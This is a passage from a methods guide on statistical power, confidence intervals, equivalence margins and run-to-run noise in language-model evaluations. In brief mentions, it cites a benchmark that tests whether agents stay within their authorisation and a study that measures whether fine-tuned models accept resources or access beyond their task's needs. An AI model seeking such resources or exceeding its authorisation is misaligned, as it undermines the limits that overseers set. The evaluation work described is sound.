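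Each row of the table shows how much the smallest detectable drop depends on the flip rate. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of methods for answering questions about long videos, illustrates this with its own results. Adding evidence to the prompt changed only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers, while selecting different video frames changed more. A 3-point gain from the added evidence was therefore more informative than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection on the same number of questions. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect the limits of their authorisation, uses 45 items per comparison. Its minimum detectable effect is 18.5 points with 10 discordant pairs and 42.4 points if all 45 are discordant.

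Nobody knows the flip rate in advance, so a plan has to assume one. In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) describe a fairness test for Iraq that compares a model's refusals on pairs of requests that differ only in the social group mentioned. Before running any model, they assumed that 30% of pairs would be discordant and calculated the smallest difference an exact test could detect. With 50 pairs, 15 of them discordant, the true split among the discordant pairs would have to be about 84 to 16 for the test to detect it, a difference of 20 points in refusal rates. An earlier plan with 30 pairs would have required a split of 91 to 9, or 25 points.

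An evaluation can have too few possible changes for any result to be significant. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, studied methods that check a model's answer and sometimes replace it. A perfect method would change results only on items that the model first got wrong. In one comparison, the method could have corrected at most four such errors, but the exact test requires six, so even a perfect method could not have shown a significant improvement. Sethi reports noticing this only after running the study. Robustness tests have a similar limit, because a perturbation can break only answers that were right to begin with. If a model solves 5 of 60 hard problems, no perturbation can produce a significant drop in the exact test.

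### An error that halves the sample

Many power calculators handle only unpaired comparisons, and it is easy to omit a factor of two when adapting their output to a paired design. Kotawala's example compares scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the item differences is 0.327, so the formula above gives 1,028 items.

The shortcut takes 736 from a textbook formula for unpaired proportions and multiplies it by one minus the correlation to account for pairing, which gives 515. The multiplication is valid, but the 736 includes the noise of only one of the two scores. The difference between two scores contains the noise of both, so the starting figure should be 1,471 and the result 1,030. The small remaining discrepancy comes from rounding in the approximation.

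An evaluator who relied on the shortcut's figure of 515 would expect 80% power but have only 51%. Across 40 real comparisons, the shortcut also typically gave half the correct number, with a median ratio of 0.50. Kotawala does not claim that published evaluations have made this mistake. Evaluators can easily avoid it by calculating the variance of the item differences directly, or by testing a calculator on a case with a known answer.

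### Why significant drops from small sets are too large

Low power also leads evaluators who do find a significant drop to overestimate its size. With 100 items and a flip rate of 14%, only observed drops above about 7 points are significant. If the true drop is 3 points, every significant estimate of it is more than double that.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, gave this problem a vocabulary. A *Type M* error is an error of magnitude, and they measure it with the exaggeration ratio, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. A *Type S* error is an error of sign, where the estimate is significant but points in the wrong direction. Both follow from the true effect and the standard error. For the 100-item design, the normal approximation gives:

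| True drop | Power | Average significant estimate | Exaggeration | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6% | 8.8 points | 8.8 times | 22% |
| 3 points | 13% | 9.1 points | 3.0 times | 2% |
| 6 points | 37% | 9.8 points | 1.6 times | under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 79% | 11.3 points | 1.1 times | practically none |

The third column hardly changes as the true drop goes from 1 point to 6. An evaluator who gets a significant result from this design will typically report a change of about 9 or 10 points, so the reported figure depends more on the size of the test set than on the fragility of the model. The exact test makes this worse because, with 14 discordant pairs, it requires a split of at least 12 to 2, which is an observed drop of 10 points.

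Even a set with thousands of cases can be small in this sense. Gelman and Carlin examine a survey of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had more daughters than other parents, by 8 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.015. Other research on the sex ratio at birth had found differences of around 1 point or less. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from this survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would exaggerate the effect about eightfold.

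Benchmarks of ordinary size have a milder form of the same problem. Card and colleagues simulated a comparison on 500 items in which one model was truly 2 points better and the two models agreed on 90% of items. The power was about 25%, and significant results overstated the gain by a factor of 1.9. With 2,000 items, the power rose to nearly 80% and the factor fell to 1.1.

Not everyone thinks evaluators should calculate these quantities. Lakens, a psychologist who writes on research methods, argues in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) that their main use is to persuade. He points out that Gelman does not use the method, although the 2014 article recommends it to others. Gelman had already said that he does not use it in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016), explaining that he prefers not to summarise results by statistical significance at all.

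This complaint about the recommendation is fair, but the exaggeration is a mathematical consequence of filtering results by significance. An evaluator who reports every drop, significant or not, avoids the filter, but readers and journals may still single out the striking ones. Headlines about fragile models will overstate the drops as long as they rely on significant results from small tests.

### Why low power makes a finding less credible

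A significant result is more likely to be a false positive when the test set is small, because a test on a small set detects fewer real drops while its false positive rate stays at 5%.

Suppose that evaluators test 1,000 perturbations. For 200 of them the true drop is 6 points, and the other 800 make no difference on average. At the 5% level, about 40 of the harmless perturbations will give a significant result. With 300 items per test, the power is 80%, so the evaluators detect 160 of the real drops. Of the 200 significant results, 80% are then genuine. With 100 items per test, they detect only 74 of the real drops, and the genuine share falls to 65%. If the real drops were 3 points, tests with 100 items would detect about 25 of them, and most of the significant results would be false.

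The 20% share of real effects is invented, and the outcome depends heavily on it. If 800 of the 1,000 perturbations had real 6-point effects, 97% of the significant results would be genuine even with 100 items. A high share seems plausible for robustness tests, since changing a question's wording or layout probably affects accuracy at least slightly. Gelman and Carlin make a similar point about the human sciences, where they think it is usually artificial to ask whether an effect is present or absent. An evaluator who agrees should worry less about false alarms and more about exaggerated effect sizes.

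### Power computed after the result

After a disappointing test result, researchers sometimes calculate the test's power using the effect it just observed. Some statistical packages print this "observed power" automatically. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles in 19 scientific journals that recommended power calculations after an experiment, and at least two journals whose policies asked for them.

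They object that observed power contains no new information, because it is the p-value in another form. A result with a p-value of exactly 0.05 always has an observed power of about 50%, and a larger p-value always means a lower observed power. In the worked example, the observed drop is 6 points, and the power for a true drop of 6 points is 37%. This figure is useful for planning the next evaluation, since it shows that 100 items are too few to detect a drop of that size reliably. But it adds nothing to the interpretation of the current result, because any test of this kind with a p-value near 0.10 has an observed power near 37%.

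Interpreting null results by their observed power also leads to a contradiction. The usual argument is that if the power was high and the test still found nothing, there is probably nothing to find. If two evaluations fail to reach significance, one with a p-value of 0.06 and the other with 0.60, the first has the higher observed power. By this argument it gives stronger support for "no effect", even though it came much closer to showing one.

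Hoenig and Heisey raise the same objection to the more respectable-looking practice of treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit after a null result. The minimum detectable effect describes the design before the data arrive, so it doesn't reflect the observed result. In the worked example, the model lost 6 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is compatible with a true drop of 10 or even 13 points. The lack of a significant result therefore doesn't show that the true drop is smaller than 10 points, even though the design would probably have detected a drop of that size.

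*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a pilot study of how models differ when they use the same stored memory, illustrates a subtler version. A change to the memory shifted its main score by 0.009, which was not significant with 172 items. The study reports that it could have detected a shift of about 0.033 and that detecting 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many items. The 0.033 figure is informative about the design, but the estimate of how many more items are needed treats the observed shift as the true one, even though its 95% interval ran from −0.014 to 0.033. If the true shift were 0.033, the existing 172 items would be about enough to detect it, and if it were zero, no number of items would be enough.

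Kotawala's own diagnostic comes close to the practice that Hoenig and Heisey criticise. It divides the number of items in a benchmark by the number required to detect the observed gap with 80% power. Kotawala acknowledges that for a single comparison this ratio carries no more information than the p-value, but defends it as easier to interpret. The ratio makes it easy to see that a benchmark that yields a p-value of 0.05 has only about half the items needed for 80% power. If the observed effect were exactly right, a repeat of the same size would miss significance about half the time.

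Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) disputes how far the objection reaches. It argues that power computed after a study is not automatically invalid, and that researchers are wrong to treat power computed beforehand as always desirable. This seems right, because the validity of the calculation depends on where the effect size comes from. A calculation made in advance is no better if it takes its effect size from a small pilot that overestimated the effect by chance. Gelman and Carlin's calculations are legitimate even after the data are in because they take the effect size from outside the study.

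### Choosing the effect to plan for

The most practical target for planning is the smallest drop that would change a decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends writing this threshold down before the results arrive, so that researchers cannot redefine what counts as important to fit the observed difference. Lenth (2001), in *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, gives the example of a blood-pressure trial with a target reduction of 15 millimetres of mercury. Doctors use these units, so the researchers can argue about whether a reduction of that size is worth having. Robustness tests measure drops in percentage points. If a hospital would reject a model that loses 5 points when patients phrase things differently, the evaluation should have good power to detect a 5-point drop, which takes about 430 items at a flip rate of 14%.

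Gelman and Carlin warn that the smallest important effect may be much larger than any effect likely to exist. A test planned around a 10-point drop will have little power if real drops are around 3 points, and its significant results will exaggerate the drop. They prefer to take the effect size from earlier research. Because published estimates are often inflated too, they advise trying a range of values that includes some smaller than those published.

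An evaluator can use both recommendations, the decision threshold to choose the size of the set and the outside estimate to interpret a significant result. For instance, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) changed single attributes of the inputs to several models and compared their decisions on 766 to 2,500 pairs. The biases it detected averaged 3.4 points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. An evaluator who expects a similarly subtle perturbation to have effects of this size should treat a significant 9-point drop on 100 items as a probable overestimate.

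The evaluator also has to assume a flip rate, and the number of items needed depends heavily on it. If the rate is 25% instead of 14%, detecting a 5-point drop takes about 780 items instead of 430. Card and colleagues suggest estimating agreement between the two conditions from a separate validation set or from earlier comparisons on similar tasks. A small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 3 of 20 pilot items flip, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%, so it is wise to plan for a rate well above the one observed. Recording several answers per item can also reduce the variance, but only the part that comes from the model answering the same item differently each time.

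Sometimes the calculation requires more items than the evaluator can get. Researchers in this position often raise the target effect until the formula returns the number of items they already have, a practice known as the "sample size samba". With 100 items and a flip rate of 14%, that means declaring that only drops of at least 10 points matter. If a 5-point drop would change the decision, it is more honest to keep the 5-point target and report that the evaluation has about a 27% chance of detecting it.

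## Confidence intervals in small samples, and what a null result shows

An evaluator with too few items for good power can still report how uncertain the result is, usually with a 95% confidence interval. The usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. With few items, this approximation can be poor, and the interval is then usually too narrow.

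### Where the usual interval fails

The usual confidence interval is calculated with a standard error based on the observed score. At a score of 0% or 100%, this standard error is zero, so the interval has no width. A model that answers 20 of 20 items correctly then appears to have an accuracy of exactly 100%, but a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score on 20 items 36% of the time. When the score is just below 100%, the interval can extend above 100%. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 85% to 105%.

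Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question test of tool use and the 15 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition.

The paired interval for a drop can fail in the same way. If no result changes between the two conditions, the interval has zero width. If a model loses 4 of 50 items and gains none, the formula gives an interval of 0.5 to 15.5 points for the drop. This excludes zero, although the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.125 for four discordant pairs.

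### How often the intervals miss

Bowyer and colleagues used simulated data to test how often an interval contains the true accuracy, because in a simulation the true accuracy is known. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they generated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in total. They then calculated several kinds of interval for every set and measured the coverage of each kind, which is the share of its intervals that contain the true accuracy. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

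With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed items, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies, and coverage is worst near 0% and 100%. For 100 items, the binomial distribution gives 94% coverage when the true accuracy is 50% but only 88% when it is 95%. The usual interval is therefore least reliable for models that solve nearly every item, which are often the ones an evaluator hopes to call robust.

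Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same questions, usually with positively correlated results. On small question sets, every method except the Bayesian ones produced intervals that contained the true value much less often than stated. This is weaker evidence about robustness tests, because the simulation drew the two models' accuracies independently, which makes them differ by 33 points on average. In further simulations with equal accuracies, the usual paired interval did about as well as the Bayesian one. A paraphrase test with a true drop of a few points is much closer to the equal-accuracy case.

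When questions come in groups, such as several about one passage, even confidence intervals based on a standard error adjusted for the grouping had poor coverage in small sets. Only intervals from a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every size.

Wang accepts that the normal approximation works poorly below a few hundred questions, but replies that with 100 questions the errors are significant only in the tails. Such errors would matter mainly for very high confidence levels and extreme p-values. Wang therefore applies the approximation to sets of more than about 100 questions. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately give no size at which the approximation becomes safe, because that depends on the data.

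Wang's reply seems about right for a paired test of a small drop on 100 items. Fagerland and colleagues' calculations support it, since the chi-squared McNemar test never had a false positive rate above 5.4%. The reply is less convincing for a single score near 100%, and it doesn't cover sets of 20 or 30 items. There is little reason to use the usual interval for a single score, since better ones take milliseconds to calculate.

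### Three better intervals for a single score

The *Wilson interval* contains every true accuracy that would make the observed score unsurprising. For each candidate accuracy, it calculates the standard error from that candidate instead of from the observed score, and it keeps the candidates that lie within 1.96 of these standard errors. With z = 1.96, an observed score p and n items, the limits are

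(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The centre moves from the observed score towards 50%, which keeps the interval inside the possible range and stops it from shrinking to nothing.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities. For 19 correct answers out of 20, the lower limit is the accuracy at which a model would get 19 or more right 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the accuracy at which it would get 19 or fewer right 2.5% of the time. This guarantees coverage of at least 95%, but the interval is often wider than necessary.

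The *Beta-posterior interval* is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluator believes before seeing the data. Here, the prior makes every accuracy from 0 to 1 equally likely. After the test, the accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + the number right and 1 + the number wrong, and the interval is the middle 95% of this distribution. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, which is not true of an ordinary confidence interval.

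| Method | 19 of 20 correct | 20 of 20 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 85.4% to 104.5% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |

The three alternatives give similar intervals, which differ greatly from the usual formula's, particularly at the lower limit. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval. The Beta interval depends on the prior, and in their tests it was too wide when the true accuracies were clustered instead of spread evenly, though this effect faded quickly as the number of questions grew.

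### The recommended method for a paired comparison

For two conditions on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method that uses all four cells of the paired table. It has four steps:

1. Draw 10,000 candidate combinations of an accuracy on the originals, an accuracy on the paraphrases and a correlation between them. The accuracies come from a uniform prior, and the correlation from a prior that favours positive values.
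2. For each combination, calculate the probability of each of the four cells.
3. Weight the combination by how probable it makes the observed counts (72, 10, 4 and 14 in the worked example).
4. Resample the combinations according to their weights, and take the middle 95% of the differences in accuracy as the interval.

A simpler Bayesian calculation puts a uniform prior directly on the four cells. For the worked example, it gives an interval of about −1.5 to 13.4 points for the drop, while the usual paired formula gives −1.2 to 13.2. The choice of method hardly matters here, because the set has 100 items and 14 discordant pairs, but it would matter for the model that lost 4 of 50 items and gained none.

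### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "robust"

The interval in the worked example includes zero, so the test found no significant drop. It also includes a drop of 13 points, which would rule the model out for many uses. An evaluator therefore could not conclude from these data either that the model is robust to paraphrasing or that it is fragile.

Under its prior, the simpler Bayesian calculation gives a 94% probability that paraphrasing lowers the model's accuracy, and a little over a 50% probability that it lowers it by more than 5 points. This is poor evidence that wording makes no difference. As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains, a nonsignificant p-value is consistent both with two methods being equivalent and with a test that lacked the power to tell them apart.

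Claims of equivalence often lack sufficient evidence. Singh collected published claims that a compressed model performs as well as its original, from method papers, model cards and vendors' documentation. None of the 16 eligible claims came with a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would still count as equivalent, or with item-by-item results for the relevant tasks. Five came with too little information to assess numerically. Singh does not call any of the claims false, since a model may well be equivalent to its original even if nobody has shown it.

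### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

To show that a drop is small, an evaluator first has to choose a margin, which is the limit on what counts as small. The usual null hypothesis is that there is no drop, but here it is that the true drop is at least as large as the margin, so the evaluator needs evidence that the drop is smaller.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the usual definitions of two such tests. A *non-inferiority test* checks whether the perturbed score is worse by less than the margin. The evaluator can claim this if the upper limit of the 95% interval for the drop is below the margin. An *equivalence test* checks whether the difference is smaller than the margin in both directions, which requires the whole 90% interval to lie between minus and plus the margin.

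The equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, one for a drop as large as the margin and one for a gain as large. The true difference cannot be both, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence stays at 5%. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* uses a stricter criterion, in which the 95% interval must fit inside the margin.

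With a margin of 5 points, the worked example fails both tests, because the 95% interval reaches 13 points and the 90% interval runs from about 0 to 12. The result is therefore inconclusive.

Most robustness tests only need to show non-inferiority, since a paraphrase that makes the model more accurate is rarely a problem. Equivalence is the better target if the evaluator wants to show that wording doesn't change the score in either direction. Neither test shows that individual answers are stable, because many losses and gains can cancel out.

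A difference can be statistically significant and still lie within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, compared each model's results in the two languages on 900 matched items. The difference was significant for four models under McNemar's test, but was at most 4.8 points for each of them. All 12 models that scored high enough to be tested were equivalent across languages within a margin of 10 points.

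### How many items an equivalence test needs

Suppose the true drop is zero. The observed drop will vary around zero, and its 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to each side. For the interval to fit inside the margin in 80% of repeated evaluations, the margin has to leave another 1.28 standard errors of room on each side, because 80% of a normal distribution lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its mean. This gives

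n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × flip rate / margin².

| Margin | Flip rate 5% | Flip rate 14% | Flip rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,070 | 3,000 | 6,420 |
| 5 points | 170* | 480 | 1,030 |
| 10 points | 43* | 120 | 260 |

An asterisk marks designs that expect fewer than ten discordant pairs, where the normal approximation is unreliable.

At a flip rate of 14%, showing equivalence within 5 points requires about 480 items, slightly more than the 430 needed to detect a 5-point drop. A non-inferiority test at the same margin requires about 440, or 350 if the evaluator accepts a one-sided 5% level. With the 100 items of the worked example, the 90% interval extends 6 points to each side, so even an observed drop of zero could not show equivalence within 5 points. That would take at least about 150 items.

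These figures optimistically assume that the perturbation has no average effect. If the true drop is 2 points, it is only 3 points below the margin, and the equivalence test needs about 960 items. If the true drop is 3 points, the test needs about 2,150.

Singh publishes similar tables for compressed models, but the formula behind them uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28. The value 0.84 is correct for a one-sided test, but an equivalence test can fail on either side. Only 60% of a normal distribution lies within 0.84 standard deviations of its mean, so the sample sizes in the tables give 60% power instead of the stated 80%. They should be about 40% larger.

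In Singh's tables, the number of items needed depends on how often compression changes the results, not on how hard the questions are. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates 2,164 items for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 749 for GPQA, a set of much harder science questions. Compression typically changed 14% of the results on MMLU but under 5% on GPQA.

When a test set is too small to show equivalence, it is sensible not to claim it. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), which tested models on the entrance exam for American law schools, used an equivalence margin of 2 points on 1,037 questions but ran no equivalence test on a separate set of 77. On 77 questions, the 90% interval could fit inside that margin only if no result changed.

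A large number of items doesn't help if the evaluator hasn't recorded which results are paired. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 points between two conditions with 5,000 instances each, but the test used only the averages of three runs. The saved individual results weren't linked across conditions, so a paired test wasn't possible. The paper describes its equivalence claim as suggestive.

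### Choosing and justifying the margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared 15 pairs of conditions with 530 cases in each condition. Three pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 points, and all 15 were equivalent with a margin of 10. An evaluator who chose the margin after seeing these results could have reported either finding.

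The evaluator should therefore choose and justify the margin before seeing the data. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends basing it on a practical criterion, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than a round number. A 5-point margin is easier to defend for a hospital that has already set 5 points as its limit than for "robustness" in general.

Published justifications for margins vary in quality. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fixed a margin of 5 points in advance for comparing the eight models in what it calls the ceiling group, on 62 questions. It argues that 5 points is an order of magnitude smaller than the gap of 30 to 48 points between this group and its high-fidelity group. The gap is actually six to ten times the margin, and it is weak evidence of how large a difference would matter to a user. *PRISM*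 (2026), a study of interventions on the internal activity of models, added a margin of 7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the results were known, and therefore labels the analysis exploratory.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points on a seven-point rating scale before the main run. He chose it because it was the smallest difference of practical interest and the smallest his pilot studies could resolve. The second reason is weaker, since a design's precision doesn't determine which differences matter. With 220 prompts, a 4-bit version of one model was equivalent to the original, and a 3-bit version was clearly worse. Within single subjects, most of which had 40 prompts, several comparisons showed neither equivalence nor a clear decline, and Kaplan reports these as undetermined.

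Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify any fixed margin and should stop testing against one. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data support. In the worked example, this is the one-sided 95% upper limit for the drop, about 12 points. The hospital can then consider the consequences of a 12-point drop and decide without relying on someone else's margin.

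The idea of taking the margin from the data goes back to Westlake's work in the 1970s, but regulators of clinical trials adopted fixed margins instead, and the European Medicines Agency kept them in draft rules in 2025. Critics object that a margin taken from the data always passes a test on the same data, and would pass only half the time in an identical repeat of the study. Koobs and Koning answer that such a margin is not meant as a test, and that a method should be judged by how well it supports decisions.

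Their argument is persuasive for published robustness evaluations, whose readers need different margins for different uses. A fixed margin is still better when one organisation has to make one decision, because it prevents the organisation from moving the threshold to fit the result. An evaluator who reports a bound must also choose the confidence level in advance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which measured what models can report about their own computation, reports its results in this form.

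### When nothing fails

Sometimes a model keeps every answer that it first got right. Suppose there are 50 such answers and the paraphrases break none of them. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of seeing no failures in 50 independent items is (1 − q)⁵⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of q at which this probability falls to 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

A quick approximation, the "rule of three", divides 3 by the number of items and gives 6%.

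| Items with no failures | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even a perfect result on 50 items cannot show that the failure rate is below 5%, which takes 59 items without a failure. Very low rates require far more items. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates that a detector of AI-written text would have to process 2,995 human documents without a false alarm to show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

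This bound is one-sided. The upper limit of a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for 0 of 50 is 7.1%, so the evaluator should specify which one the report uses. The count should include only items that could have failed. If a model first got 40 of 50 items right and then got all 40 right again, the one-sided bound is 7.2%.

The calculation also assumes that the items are independent and that the evaluator fixed their number in advance. Fifty variants of one problem provide much less evidence than fifty separate problems. An evaluator who decides when to stop by looking at the results needs a method designed for sequential testing.

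A sample with zero failures gives no evidence that failures exist. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when a sample contains no harmful outputs, the lower Clopper-Pearson limit on their rate is zero, however many outputs the evaluator has sampled. The limit therefore can't distinguish a very rare problem from no problem at all.

### A current use: drift in model dispositions

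A second study by Kaplan, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), applies these ideas to safety by measuring whether further training changes a model's dispositions (stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests). Kaplan trained two open models on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. One set of 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, tested whether a model would turn down more resources or access than its task required. The main measure was the difference in the share of acceptable answers between a model and the same model trained only on correct advice.

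For every comparison that found no drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. Unlike in his earlier study, he did not fix the bounds in advance. He had treated 5 points as "no effect" when planning the experiments, but he writes that he did not set this as a formal margin before the measurements. Readers can still compare the bounds with their own margins.

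Confidence intervals also distinguish null results that would otherwise look alike. When 75% of the training advice was harmful, Qwen3.5-9B showed no detectable drift, and the interval ruled out changes larger than 3 points in either direction. A second training run gave a bound of 4.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B also showed no detectable drift after training on correct advice, but the results on the 30 questions could not rule out a change of 5 points. The Qwen bounds are somewhat too narrow because they don't account for differences of up to about 3 points between the servers that ran the models.

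The Qwen result held only when the model reasoned step by step before answering, as it did in the original test. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same model gave acceptable answers 30 percentage points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

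## Random variation between runs of the same model

Paired tests and confidence intervals usually use one answer per item in each condition, so run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same item, affects every drop and flip rate. Pairing does not remove this noise. An evaluator can measure it by repeating the evaluation and reduce it by averaging several answers per item.

### Where the variation comes from

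A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. Lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens, and at zero the software always picks the most likely one.

A model's output often varies between runs even at a temperature of zero, which should in principle make it repeatable. This happens because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to server load. A server processes many users' requests together, and the number it handles at once can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a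 rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

A Qwen3 model asked 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, at a temperature of zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 were the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with this approach.

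Rounding can also change accuracy. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, the accuracy of one small reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9 points on AIME'24, a short mathematics competition, and 1 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. With 32-bit numbers, the variation almost disappeared. On AIME'24, models that did not write out long reasoning varied by less than 2 points.

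For agents, the computing environment also affects results. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Such differences in setup act as noise if the evaluator doesn't notice them. Anthropic also saw pass rates change with the time of day, though it did not measure this formally. An evaluator who runs the original tasks in the morning and the perturbed ones in the evening could therefore mistake the effect of a slow server for fragility in the model. Mixing the two conditions in random order is safer.

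Language models used as graders add noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), models judged the same answers three times. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the most consistent judge gave the same verdict all three times in only 61% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 45% of the variance in two small judge models' scores was noise within the same question. Averaging repeated grades reduces this noise, but *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, notes that it does not remove a judge's consistent biases.

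### How much agents vary

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two agent programs and at two temperatures, ten times per combination, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points.

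Small differences early in an attempt can change its outcome. In one pair of runs at a temperature of zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

Many individual tasks change result between runs, but the gains and losses mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of the score is only 1.5 points. For a fixed set of n items, the expected flip rate between two identical runs is 2n times the squared standard deviation of the score. With 500 tasks, that is 2 × 500 × 0.015², or 22.5%, so about 110 tasks would change result. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. Over five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

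Results vary between runs much more on some tasks than on others. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on each of 32 test scenarios. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. Most of the variation in its overall score came from whether it completed the task rather than from the judge's ratings. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.68, although every run started from an identical environment.

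### Splitting the variance in two

Let p be the probability that the model answers a given item correctly. Item-sampling noise arises because p differs between items, and run-to-run noise because each answer is a random draw with probability p. The two add up:

variance of one result = variance of p across items + average of p(1 − p).

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the items and a 50% chance on the other half, for an average of 70%. Each item's chance is 0.2 away from the average, so the variance between items is 0.2², or 0.04. The run-to-run variance is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. They add up to 0.21, which matches the usual formula (0.7 × 0.3). The ordinary standard error from one answer per item therefore includes both kinds of variation.

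If the model answers each item K times and the evaluator averages the results, only the run-to-run part of the variance shrinks, to 0.17/K. With 100 items, the standard error of the score falls from 4.6 points with one answer per item to 2.4 points with ten. More answers per item cannot reduce it below 2.0 points, the standard error from item sampling alone.

Pairing makes run-to-run noise a larger share of the variance, because it cancels the shared difficulty of the items but not the randomness of the separate answers. Suppose a paraphrase leaves accuracy at 90% on the easier half of the items and lowers it from 50% to 38% on the harder half, a true drop of 6 points overall. The drop is 0 on one half and 12 points on the other, so its variance across items is only 0.0036. With one answer per version, the run-to-run noise of both conditions adds up to 0.333, which is 99% of the variance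 of the measured drop. With 100 items, the standard error of the drop is 5.8 points with one answer per version and 1.9 points with ten.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had models with web search answer each question 64 times and measured how much of the variance in scores came from differences between questions. On the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, these differences accounted for 30% of the variance for GPT-4o, and the other 70% was run-to-run noise. For GPT-5, which was more accurate, they accounted for 63% on the same questions and about 75% on easier ones. These shares are for single scores, and the run-to-run share would usually be larger in a paired comparison.

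### Wang's measurements

Wang measured both kinds of noise across many models and benchmarks with what he calls the all-pairs paired method. It takes every pair of models with similar accuracy on a benchmark, calculates the item-by-item differences between them, and splits the variance of those differences into the two kinds of noise. The split requires several answers per item, and with only one the method gives just the total variance.

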